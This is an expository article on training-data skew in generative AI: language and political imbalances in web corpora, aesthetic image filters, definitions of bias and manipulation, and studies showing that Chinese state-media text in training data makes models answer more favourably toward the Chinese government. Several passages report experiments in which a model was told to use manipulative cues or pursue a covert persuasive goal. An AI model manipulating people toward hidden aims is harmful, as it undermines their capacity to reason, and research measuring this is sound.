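# Training-data bias in generative AI and the emotional influence of its output on audiences

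## How generative models learn from data, and what bias and emotional influence mean

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from a large collection of existing examples, called its training corpus, and produces new text, pictures, sound or video. A typical corpus contains far more of some languages, occupations and opinions than others. Such an imbalance, measured against a stated reference, is called a skew, and it can carry over into the model's output. Output has a slant when it consistently favours one side of a disputed question, and people who read, watch or write with it may adopt some of that slant. Many fear that emotional wording or imagery strengthens this effect. Some of the disagreement on these subjects arises because researchers define "bias" and "manipulation" in conflicting ways.

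### From a corpus to a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting what comes next. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), written for engineers outside the field, explains that software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The nurse picked up", it might give "her" 12% and "his" 4% (invented figures). Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the training text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside it, to make that token more probable.

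The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. If "her" follows such phrases three times as often as "his" in the corpus, a model minimizes its average penalty by matching that three-to-one ratio in its probabilities. A perfect learner would therefore reproduce the corpus's frequencies, including any skew, and training does not test whether those frequencies are accurate or fair. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it and predicts again from the longer text. A mechanism called attention lets other words in the text change each prediction, so a nearby "river" affects how the model interprets "bank".

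Picture generators learn from images with captions. *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (2024) describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution, p(Y | X, θ), where Y is the picture, X the user's prompt and θ the parameters that hold the patterns of the training images. Stable Diffusion is a much-studied example. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that versions 1.4 and 1.5 learned from the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned web images.

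Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, divide text-to-image systems into a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, a network that generates the image, and a component that compresses images to save computation. In a diffusion model, training adds random noise to images, and the network learns to remove it using the captions as a guide. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The text encoder has often already been trained on internet data, so an image model can inherit associations from both that data and its own training data. If the encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, the range of likely images narrows before generation begins. Other systems combine text and images more closely. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes training on the joint distribution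 of online images and text, followed by heavy post-training.

Pre-training, the prediction exercise described above, is the first and largest stage. It produces a model that continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns this raw model into a product. In the recipe that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people first wrote example answers for the system to imitate. Others then ranked competing answers, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and further training pushed the language model towards answers that the second model scored highly.

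According to Türkoğlu, post-training InstructGPT took about 65 units of computation, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model it was built on. Even so, people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The judgements came from about 40 people, mostly English speakers, so post-training adds a second, much smaller human sample with its own leanings. It also did not remove the biases left by pre-training, since InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of gender and social bias. Describing training as two stages is now a simplification, because *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that frontier models include a "midtraining" stage in between, about which developers have published little.

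### Where the concern came from

Concern about bias in language software predates chatbots. In the 2010s, such software commonly represented each word as a list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a corpus, so that words with similar uses got similar lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016 and Caliskan and colleagues in 2017 showed that these lists encoded stereotypes. For example, gender-neutral job titles had lists closer to those of words for one gender than the other. Nobody had programmed in these associations, which came from how people write. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in language models, still cites both studies as its examples of the problem.

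Around 2021, researchers turned their attention to the scale of training data. According to Türkoğlu, Bender et al. argued that year that a larger corpus may not represent more people fairly, because web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that already dominate. Generated text could then repeat or amplify biases that harm marginalised groups. They advised teams to collect only as much data as they had the resources to document. Birhane et al. and Dodge et al. also reported on biases in large web datasets in 2021.

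### Bias as departure from a reference

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally as "deviation from a standard", so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their example from the United States, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the general population, but whether either is a moral bias depends on what the distribution ought to be, which cannot be determined from statistics.

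The philosopher Thomas Kelly adds that the departure must be systematic. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Bias* illustrates this with a biased coin, which regularly departs from the pattern of a fair one. For the same reason, a single picture of a male doctor is not evidence of bias. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, an article from the German digital research institute bidt, points out that the pattern appears only over many pictures. The article also distinguishes how often a group appears from how the pictures portray it, since a model could draw equal numbers of men and women and still make the men look competent and the women warm.

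*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether a unified definition of bias in AI exists, but a simple subtraction is mostly sufficient for counts of people in images. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as an attribute's share in the output minus its share in an ideal reference distribution, and measures bias in the training data the same way. Under this definition, the controversy is about which reference to choose.

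Studies often measure bias against one of three references. The first is the real population, usually taken from a census or labour statistics. The second is the training corpus. If an imbalance is larger in the output than in comparable training data, it is called bias amplification. The third is an ideal of equal shares for every group or, for text on disputed questions, even-handed treatment of the sides.

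In an invented occupation, women are 40% of the workforce, 30% of the people in a model's training pictures and 10% of the people in the pictures it generates. The top row of the table gives the model's departures in percentage points, and the other rows show what would happen if its developers raised women's share.

| Women's share of output | Against the workforce (40%) | Against the corpus (30%) | Against equal shares (50%) |
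|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | −20 | −40 |
| 30% | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| 40% | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 50% | +10 | +20 | 0 |

When women appear in 10% of the pictures, they are underrepresented by every reference, though by different amounts. The share is 30 points below the workforce figure. Ten of those points were already missing from the corpus and the other 20 were lost afterwards, which matters to anyone deciding what to repair. If a developer raises the share to 30%, the model matches its training data but still shows too few women compared with the labour statistics. At 40%, the pictures match the workforce but show more women than the corpus does. No share in the table matches every reference.

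How much a model seems to amplify bias can depend on which part of its training data is compared with its output. Seshadri and colleagues found that women were 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images and 10% in its output, which looks like strong amplification. But the researchers' prompts did not mention gender, and among training images whose captions also did not mention it, women were already 10% of the engineers.

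Each reference has a drawback. Labour statistics give a checkable answer, but they turn existing inequality into the target, and somebody must still decide whose statistics to use. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets users choose equal shares, regional proportions or their own mix. Equal shares avoid copying present inequality but give a statistically inaccurate picture. Danks and London defend that trade-off where a system's decisions will shape the future population, and suggest that developers might then deliberately train it on data that match the desired distribution. Smith and colleagues object that most studies measure the distance to an ideal without defining an acceptable distance.

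Slant in text is even harder to measure, because no census records the correct balance of opinion. If 70% of the public supports a policy, an article that gives each side half the space treats them equally but doesn't reflect public opinion. On a question where the evidence points one way, equal space would mislead. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models for neutral summaries of reports on 1,018 political events and measured how closely each summary resembled coverage of the same event from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. A summary scores zero for bias if it resembles both equally, so the zero point depends on which outlets are chosen.

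### Emotion in the text, emotion in the reader, and changed views

The emotional tone of a text is a property of its wording, and researchers often reduce it to valence, meaning how positive or negative the text is in feeling. Tone is different from what a reader feels, and both are different from what the reader believes afterwards. For example, "The school was empty by noon" contains no emotion word but may frighten a parent, while a gushing advertisement may only irritate. A person can also cry at a charity's film without changing their opinion of foreign aid.

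*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes between what an author feels, what the author expresses, what readers think the author feels and what readers feel themselves. It notes that most labelled datasets aim to capture what the author expresses. Buechel and Hahn's *EmoBank* (2017) is an exception, with separate ratings for the writer's emotion and the reader's. It contains 10,000 English sentences, according to *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a later project on readers' responses to literature. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) adds that a sentence may be emotional only because of its place in a story, and that labelling instructions rarely specify whether to count such emotion.

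Readers often disagree about which emotion a text expresses. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), five people labelled each text, and on average only 1.81 of them chose the most common label. Readers scored 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at matching the labels that writers had given their own posts, and 0.38 when only the broad category of emotion had to match. So a software measurement of "sad" or "angry" text reflects something about the wording but rather little about any one reader.

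The link between a model's wording and people's beliefs is just as weak. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They found that how often the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt did not consistently predict whether people changed their views or behaviour.

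### Persuasion, manipulation and the emotional appeal

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. They distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons for the person to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) also uses persuasion as the umbrella term and allows that one act can combine the two. Whether an act is manipulative does not determine whether it is harmful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that rational persuasion can also cause harm. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal or exploitative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

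Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each group faces persistent counterexamples. Accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence cover subliminal messages but not nagging and guilt trips, which are done openly. Trickery accounts cover Iago's lies to Othello but miss peer pressure, while pressure accounts have the opposite problem. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that cases of manipulation share only a loose family resemblance, with no sharp boundary.

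An emotional appeal is an attempt to change a judgement by arousing a feeling such as fear, pity or pride. Some writers are suspicious of such appeals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, says emotional framing can sway people through cues other than the merits of the argument. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do not seem manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. The Golden Rule, too, works by asking people to imagine how something would feel. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* also accepts that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account.

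Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as the attempt to induce faulty states, and it treats an emotion as faulty when it does not suit the situation. Fear suits a real flood but not an invented one. This account is more convincing than a ban on emotional appeals, but it makes manipulation harder to measure because applying it requires facts from outside the text. Akbulut and colleagues use a language model to identify eight types of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear and guilt. Some of the appeals in such a count could be legitimate by Noggle's test.

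### How studies express an effect

If 40% of readers support a policy before reading an article and 45% support it afterwards, support has risen by 5 percentage points. This can also be described as a 12.5% increase, which sounds larger.

Many studies instead ask people to rate their agreement on a scale. Because scales differ, researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, a change of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues found that summaries by Google's Gemini were 0.14 standard deviations further to the right than those by OpenAI's GPT. That is a difference of 0.005 in a similarity score with a maximum of 1, which is detectable over a thousand events but too small to notice in one.

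An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome in two groups. The odds are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability that it does not happen. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its responses on public policy contained at least one. When they gave it only a covert goal, 8.8% did, which is 21.5 percentage points lower. The odds are 0.43 and 0.10, so the odds ratio is about 4.5, although the first percentage is only 3.4 times the second. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference between percentages in this way whenever the outcome is common. The label "odds ratio" can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues use it for a value of 1.90 listed beside a probability of 65.55%, and the two match only if 1.90 is plain odds.

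A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups should differ, on average, only in what they saw. Akbulut and colleagues assigned about a third of their participants to static information cards and the rest to one of two versions of the chatbot. Because the cards also favoured one side, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted material, not the effect of slanted material compared with balanced material.

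In a preregistered experiment, researchers file their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect the data. This helps guard against chance findings. Four outcomes in three subject areas and three countries make 36 possible comparisons, and at the customary 5% threshold about two would be "significant" by chance alone. Researchers can correct for the number of tests, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Preregistration also lets readers check that the researchers did not choose their comparison after seeing the results.

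## What the training data contains and how it is skewed

Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training data, so most public knowledge comes from open models released with their training data. One well-documented case is OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion. Each step in that reduction changed whose writing remained in the data.

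### Crawling the web

The documents came from Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has copied publicly available web pages since 2008 and shares the copies freely. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of its pages in July 2026. English has a larger share of websites, 49.5% in August 2026 according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, but neither figure is a share of tokens.

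*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of a slightly earlier crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
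| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but Japanese and German are more overrepresented relative to their share of speakers. Arabic's share of pages is about a sixth of its share of speakers.

Regions are harder to measure. Common Crawl estimates them from the endings of web addresses, such as .de for Germany. In 2026 European endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. A further 45% of pages are on .com or .net and could come from anywhere. North American endings account for only 1.6% because many sites there use .com or .net instead.

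The crawler can add to the imbalance. Common Crawl's notes on one crawl mention a setting that requests English content, so a multilingual site may send its English version. Newer crawls also contain more AI-written text, which is unevenly spread. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 AI-written or AI-edited text was 12.7 percentage points more common on English-only pages than on bilingual ones, up from 2.2 points in February 2023.

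Researchers can count the languages and web addresses in a crawl, but they usually can't determine the age, sex or income of the people who wrote the pages. For example, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a corpus of Somali web text, lists the writers' demographics as unknown and unrecoverable.

### Identifying languages

Software then guesses the language of each page. OLMo 3's developers kept only the English pages. In a multilingual corpus, mistakes at this step affect how much text in a small language remains.

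*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measures those mistakes by testing eight common tools on web text in 109 language varieties, labeled by volunteers who were mostly native speakers. Each tool is scored by F1, which combines the share of a language's lines that the tool finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Averaged over the languages each tool covers, the scores ranged from 43.5 to 79.3 out of 100. These scores may be too high, because the volunteers could only label pages that existing tools had already picked out.

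Religious text, often the Bible, is the only training material for many rare languages. GlotLID, the language-identification tool with the widest coverage, scored 93.0 on Bible text and 68.6 on web text, though the two tests covered different sets of languages. It also tends to select religious pages when it sorts web pages by language, so a corpus in a rare language may contain too much scripture.

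Training data can contain far more English than other languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a corpus covering 101 languages, has 2.7 trillion tokens in English and 600,000 in Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. *Structural Silence* (2026) puts the ratio of English to Bengali tokens at about 67 to 1, although it compares two separate projects to get that figure. Developers also seem to train models on a higher share of English than the web contains. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix of languages in open models' training data from the languages of random text the models generated. The estimated share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl.

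### Filtering and removing duplicates

OLMo 3's developers discarded 84.6% of their documents before they looked for duplicates. They blocked spam and adult sites, and dropped pages that were not in English or were too short, too long, too repetitive or full of symbols. Such rules can favour some sources even when they look neutral. *Reflections and New Directions* reports that C4, an older English corpus built with lists of blocked sites and words, skews heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news. Other filters are openly political. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers blocked sites linked to Russian state propaganda. Researchers have found Chinese state-media text in another open corpus.

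Most of the 38.8 billion documents that passed OLMo 3's filters were copies. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages, which made up 14% of the remaining text. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of widely republished text, since an article that appears on a hundred sites would otherwise count a hundred times in training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-copies only within each crawl, because pages that recurred across crawls were more likely to contain relevant facts. OLMo 3's developers, by contrast, removed copies across all crawls, then deliberately repeated pages that they rated as high quality.

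A classifier assigned those ratings. It was trained with chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of simple explanations written by Reddit users, as examples of high quality, and ordinary web pages as the contrast. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful explanation, which probably disadvantages diaries, sermons and campaign speeches. The developers also adjusted the mix of topics by training many small models on different mixes and choosing the mix predicted to do best on tests that focused mainly on science, medicine, mathematics and code. As a result, OLMo 3's training data contained far more science and software pages than a random sample of the web would.

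### Choosing examples for post-training

Recorded chatbot conversations, one source of post-training examples, are even more heavily in English than the web is. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations but 25.9% of internet users, and Chinese for 1.8% of the conversations but 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each.

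More web text would not necessarily solve this problem. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* points out that Persian is among the twenty most common languages in Common Crawl, and argues that the shortage is of labelled examples.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Political content is harder to count than languages. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured it in six corpora used to train the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The three models' corpora do not overlap, so a skew common to all of them cannot come simply from shared data.

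The researchers drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pre-training corpus and 200,000 from most of the others. They used all of the smallest corpus, and excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. The researchers gave the models lists of typical terms, such as "death tax" for the right and "corporate welfare" for the left, and instructed them to consider policy positions and omissions too. If only one model labelled a document left or right, the researchers kept that label. If the models gave opposite labels, they used Gemma's.

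| Corpus | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

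Between 94% and 98% of the documents in each corpus were neutral. The example answers used for fine-tuning had a smaller share of left-leaning documents than any of the pre-training corpora. They still had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, because only 523 of the 144,927 were right-leaning.

These ratios may understate the imbalance because the classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. It labelled most of the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. If it missed documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, the ratio there would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

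Neutral documents mislabelled as political could matter more. In a test on news articles, 39% of which were neutral, the classifier's left and right labels were correct about 80% of the time. Nearly everything in the corpora is neutral, so if the classifier gave a political label to just 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents, those mistakes would make up almost a third of everything it labelled left or right. The classifier did better in a further test on documents from OLMo's training data, but that test included no neutral documents and so could not detect this problem.

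Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the labelled documents came from. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents that the researchers could match to an outlet. This adds little evidence of skew, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79%, were left-leaning.

### The correlation between data and models

The researchers then asked whether the models take the same positions as their data. They chose eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection, and had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, decide whether each politically engaged document supported or opposed each one. On 200 documents that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 mini found 84% of the stances, and 78% of those it reported were correct.

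A corpus's score on an issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. For "law and order", which covers policing and public safety, the score was −0.13.

The team scored the models in a similar way, using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They put 72 versions of each statement to a model, repeating each version 30 times, and measured how consistently the model agreed or disagreed.

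Each comparison of a model with a corpus therefore has eight pairs of scores. The correlation between them, r, would be 1 if the scores had a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 if they had no linear relationship. Across seven comparisons, r averaged 0.88. It was at least 0.91 for each version of OLMo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. The Pythia result was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

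An r of 0.88 is weaker evidence that models absorb their politics from their data than it appears. There are only eight issues, and five of the seven comparisons involve versions of OLMo 3. Support is the left-wing position on four of the issues and the right-wing position on the other four. Any left-leaning corpus and any left-leaning model would both tend to score high on the first four and low on the rest, and that alone would produce a strong correlation.

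The four pre-training corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon 2's answers would therefore probably match OLMo 3's data almost as well as its own, so the correlation between a model's answers and its training data cannot show that its own corpus shaped its views. Because language models supplied the labels, any political lean in those models may have affected how they separated left, neutral and right. The labelling instructions also define left and right by the positions of the main US parties, while the statements put to the models being tested come from Europe. Ceron and colleagues say that the result is not causal and does not show that changing the data would change a model's views to match. Retraining a model on altered data could test that.

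### Defect or reflection

Ceron and colleagues do not treat the imbalance as a defect. They write "stances" rather than "bias" because many readers take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. They also reject equal balance as a goal, since giving every opinion equal space could mean including defenses of Nazism. They want developers to document what their corpora contain.

Common Crawl, by contrast, wants to correct its language imbalance. Ortiz Suarez (2024) wrote in *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl* that the data had always been biased towards English, and invited speakers of other languages to suggest websites. The aim, repeated by Skrenta (2026) in *Q2 2026 Update*, is a dataset that represents the open web. But Arabic accounts for about 0.6% of websites and 0.65% of Common Crawl's pages, so even a perfectly representative crawl would contain very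 little Arabic. *Structural Silence* attributes the similar shortage of Bengali to the economics of publishing, the concentration of technology development in English-speaking countries and a lack of investment in Bengali content.

The pre-training corpora contain 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. As a rough comparison, people labelled 1,148 of the news articles used to test the classifier as left-leaning and 627 as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.8. Those articles came from the most-visited US news outlets of 2019, so much of the corpora's imbalance may reflect who publishes online and what they write about. Left-leaning documents more often covered minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more often covered taxes, markets, Christianity and gun laws.

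That explanation is less convincing for the fine-tuning data, because developers select or write those examples for a purpose. Common keywords in the political documents in this data include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "inclusive", so some may be examples that teach a chatbot to avoid giving offence. The developers' choices clearly affect the political balance. Ceron and colleagues found almost 12 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, about twice the ratio for its successor, OLMo 3.

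### Captions and "aesthetic" filters for pictures

Image datasets inherit many of the web's skews. To build LAION-5B, the non-profit LAION took image links from Common Crawl and used each image's alternative text as its caption. Web authors write this text to describe an image to people who cannot see it, and they often leave out what they consider unremarkable. For example, a caption may mention a person's race if the person is Black but not if the person is white.

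Developers then often filter the images by how attractive they are. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that estimates how highly people would rate an image from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions that scored at least 4.5, of which about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI used the filtered images to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion.

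The predictor's standard of beauty came from a small group of people. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone and said he based some design choices on his own taste. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members rated them. Another 34% were AI-generated, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for those images. The remaining 6% were images containing logos, rated by 18 volunteers.

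Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that scored above and below 6.5. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely to pass the filter, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also passed more often than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. Among the images that passed, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 used the word "gay" and none used "non-binary". Passing is not always an advantage, because a filter that selects images of women for their looks could contribute to stereotypes in generated pictures.

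The researchers also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, ancient American, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a Western taste, but the type of object explains part of the result. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, had the lowest median score of any department, and 60 of the 177 images were Japanese woodblock prints. The predictor seems to give higher scores to flat, realistic pictures than to photographs of objects. In a second collection, of mostly modern Western art, it gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

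The filter may also affect the emotional content of the data. On the photography site, members judged each image against a contest theme, and images for negative themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned from the scores but not the themes. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may therefore rate pictures as poor because their subjects are unpleasant, which would leave fewer frightening or sad images in the training data. They did not test this directly.

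## State-controlled media in training data and its effect on answers

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies of Chinese state media that follow one skew from a corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. Only the third study tests cause and effect, by giving a model extra training text. Ceron and colleagues did no such retraining to test whether a model's political lean came from its training data. The other five studies in the *Nature* paper show where state text appears or how answers differ, but do not establish the cause.

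China's Publicity Department, which directs propaganda for the Communist Party, scripts some of the news that Chinese newspapers print. The Party also offers a curated selection of articles in its official study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. Some researchers call both kinds of text state-coordinated media.

### Matching web pages to state text

The first study searched CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus made from five collections of crawled web pages, with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. Software split each document into words, listed every sequence of five consecutive words, and used cosine similarity to compare that list with those for scripted articles and for articles from the app. This measure is 0 when two texts share no five-word sequence and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A document counted as a match at 0.2 or above. Two articles with 500 distinct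 sequences each would reach that threshold if they shared 100.

*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the researchers' companion site, reports that 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media. The share was far higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, reaching a peak of 24% for keywords about the Party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. A model trained on CulturaX would therefore be exposed to state phrasing rarely in Chinese text as a whole, but often in text about China's rulers.

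A match shows shared wording but doesn't prove that the state published the page. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that the same phrasing spreads through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who blocked only official websites would miss many of these copies.

According to the companion site, 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio in a finished training corpus may be lower, because developers often add Wikipedia separately.

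### Completing state phrases from memory

The second study looked for traces of the same text in five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion site, the researchers gave each model the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive phrases and asked it to complete them. Half of the phrases came from state-coordinated media and half from general Chinese web text. The researchers counted a completion as memorised if changing fewer than about 40% of its characters would produce the true ending.

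The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, which matched or exceeded their rates for general web text. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but weak evidence of how much state text the data contained, because official phrases recur word for word and models memorise repeated text more easily than text that appears once. A model may also be able to recite a slogan without favouring the slogan's position in its answers.

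### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

For the third study, the researchers needed a model they could retrain, so they used Llama 2 13B, whose parameters Meta has released for anyone to download. They picked it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Researchers continued pre-training Llama 2 separately on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, and general web text from CulturaX. They asked each resulting version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions but given no additional pre-training. If the extra text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

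After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80% of comparisons when the question was in Chinese. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes a starker change after further training. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, with power concentrated in the central government. The retrained model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

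This result would be hard to interpret without the two comparison corpora. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, so a few thousand Chinese documents of any kind might change how it writes about China in Chinese. The version trained on general web text measures that change. The version trained on unscripted state news helps separate the effect of the scripts from that of state outlets' usual style and subjects. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three corpora made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the largest effect and general web text the smallest.

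Some of the rise from 50% to nearly 80% therefore comes simply from training on Chinese text. The effect of the scripts is the gap between the scripted and general versions, which is smaller than the full rise. That gap may slightly underestimate the effect, because the general text also contains state phrasing. At a rate of 1.64%, about 105 of 6,400 random documents would match.

Because the researchers chose the training text themselves, the experiment shows that scripted news can cause more favourable answers. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model. The 80% rate measures how often answers were more favourable, not by how much, so one warmer adjective in four out of five answers could be enough to produce it. The scripted articles were also not mixed with other text and came late in training, when new text has more influence, as the researchers acknowledge.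 In CulturaX, there are about 60 other Chinese documents for each one that matches state media.

The extra training also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, probably because they share tokens with the training text. The effect was weaker in English than in Chinese, so the researchers could test for the same difference in models they could not retrain.

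### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models had absorbed the same kind of text, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies put the same political questions to commercial models in both languages. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each prompt was in. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions on other subjects, their choices did not differ meaningfully from chance, so GPT-3.5 was not more positive about everything in Chinese.

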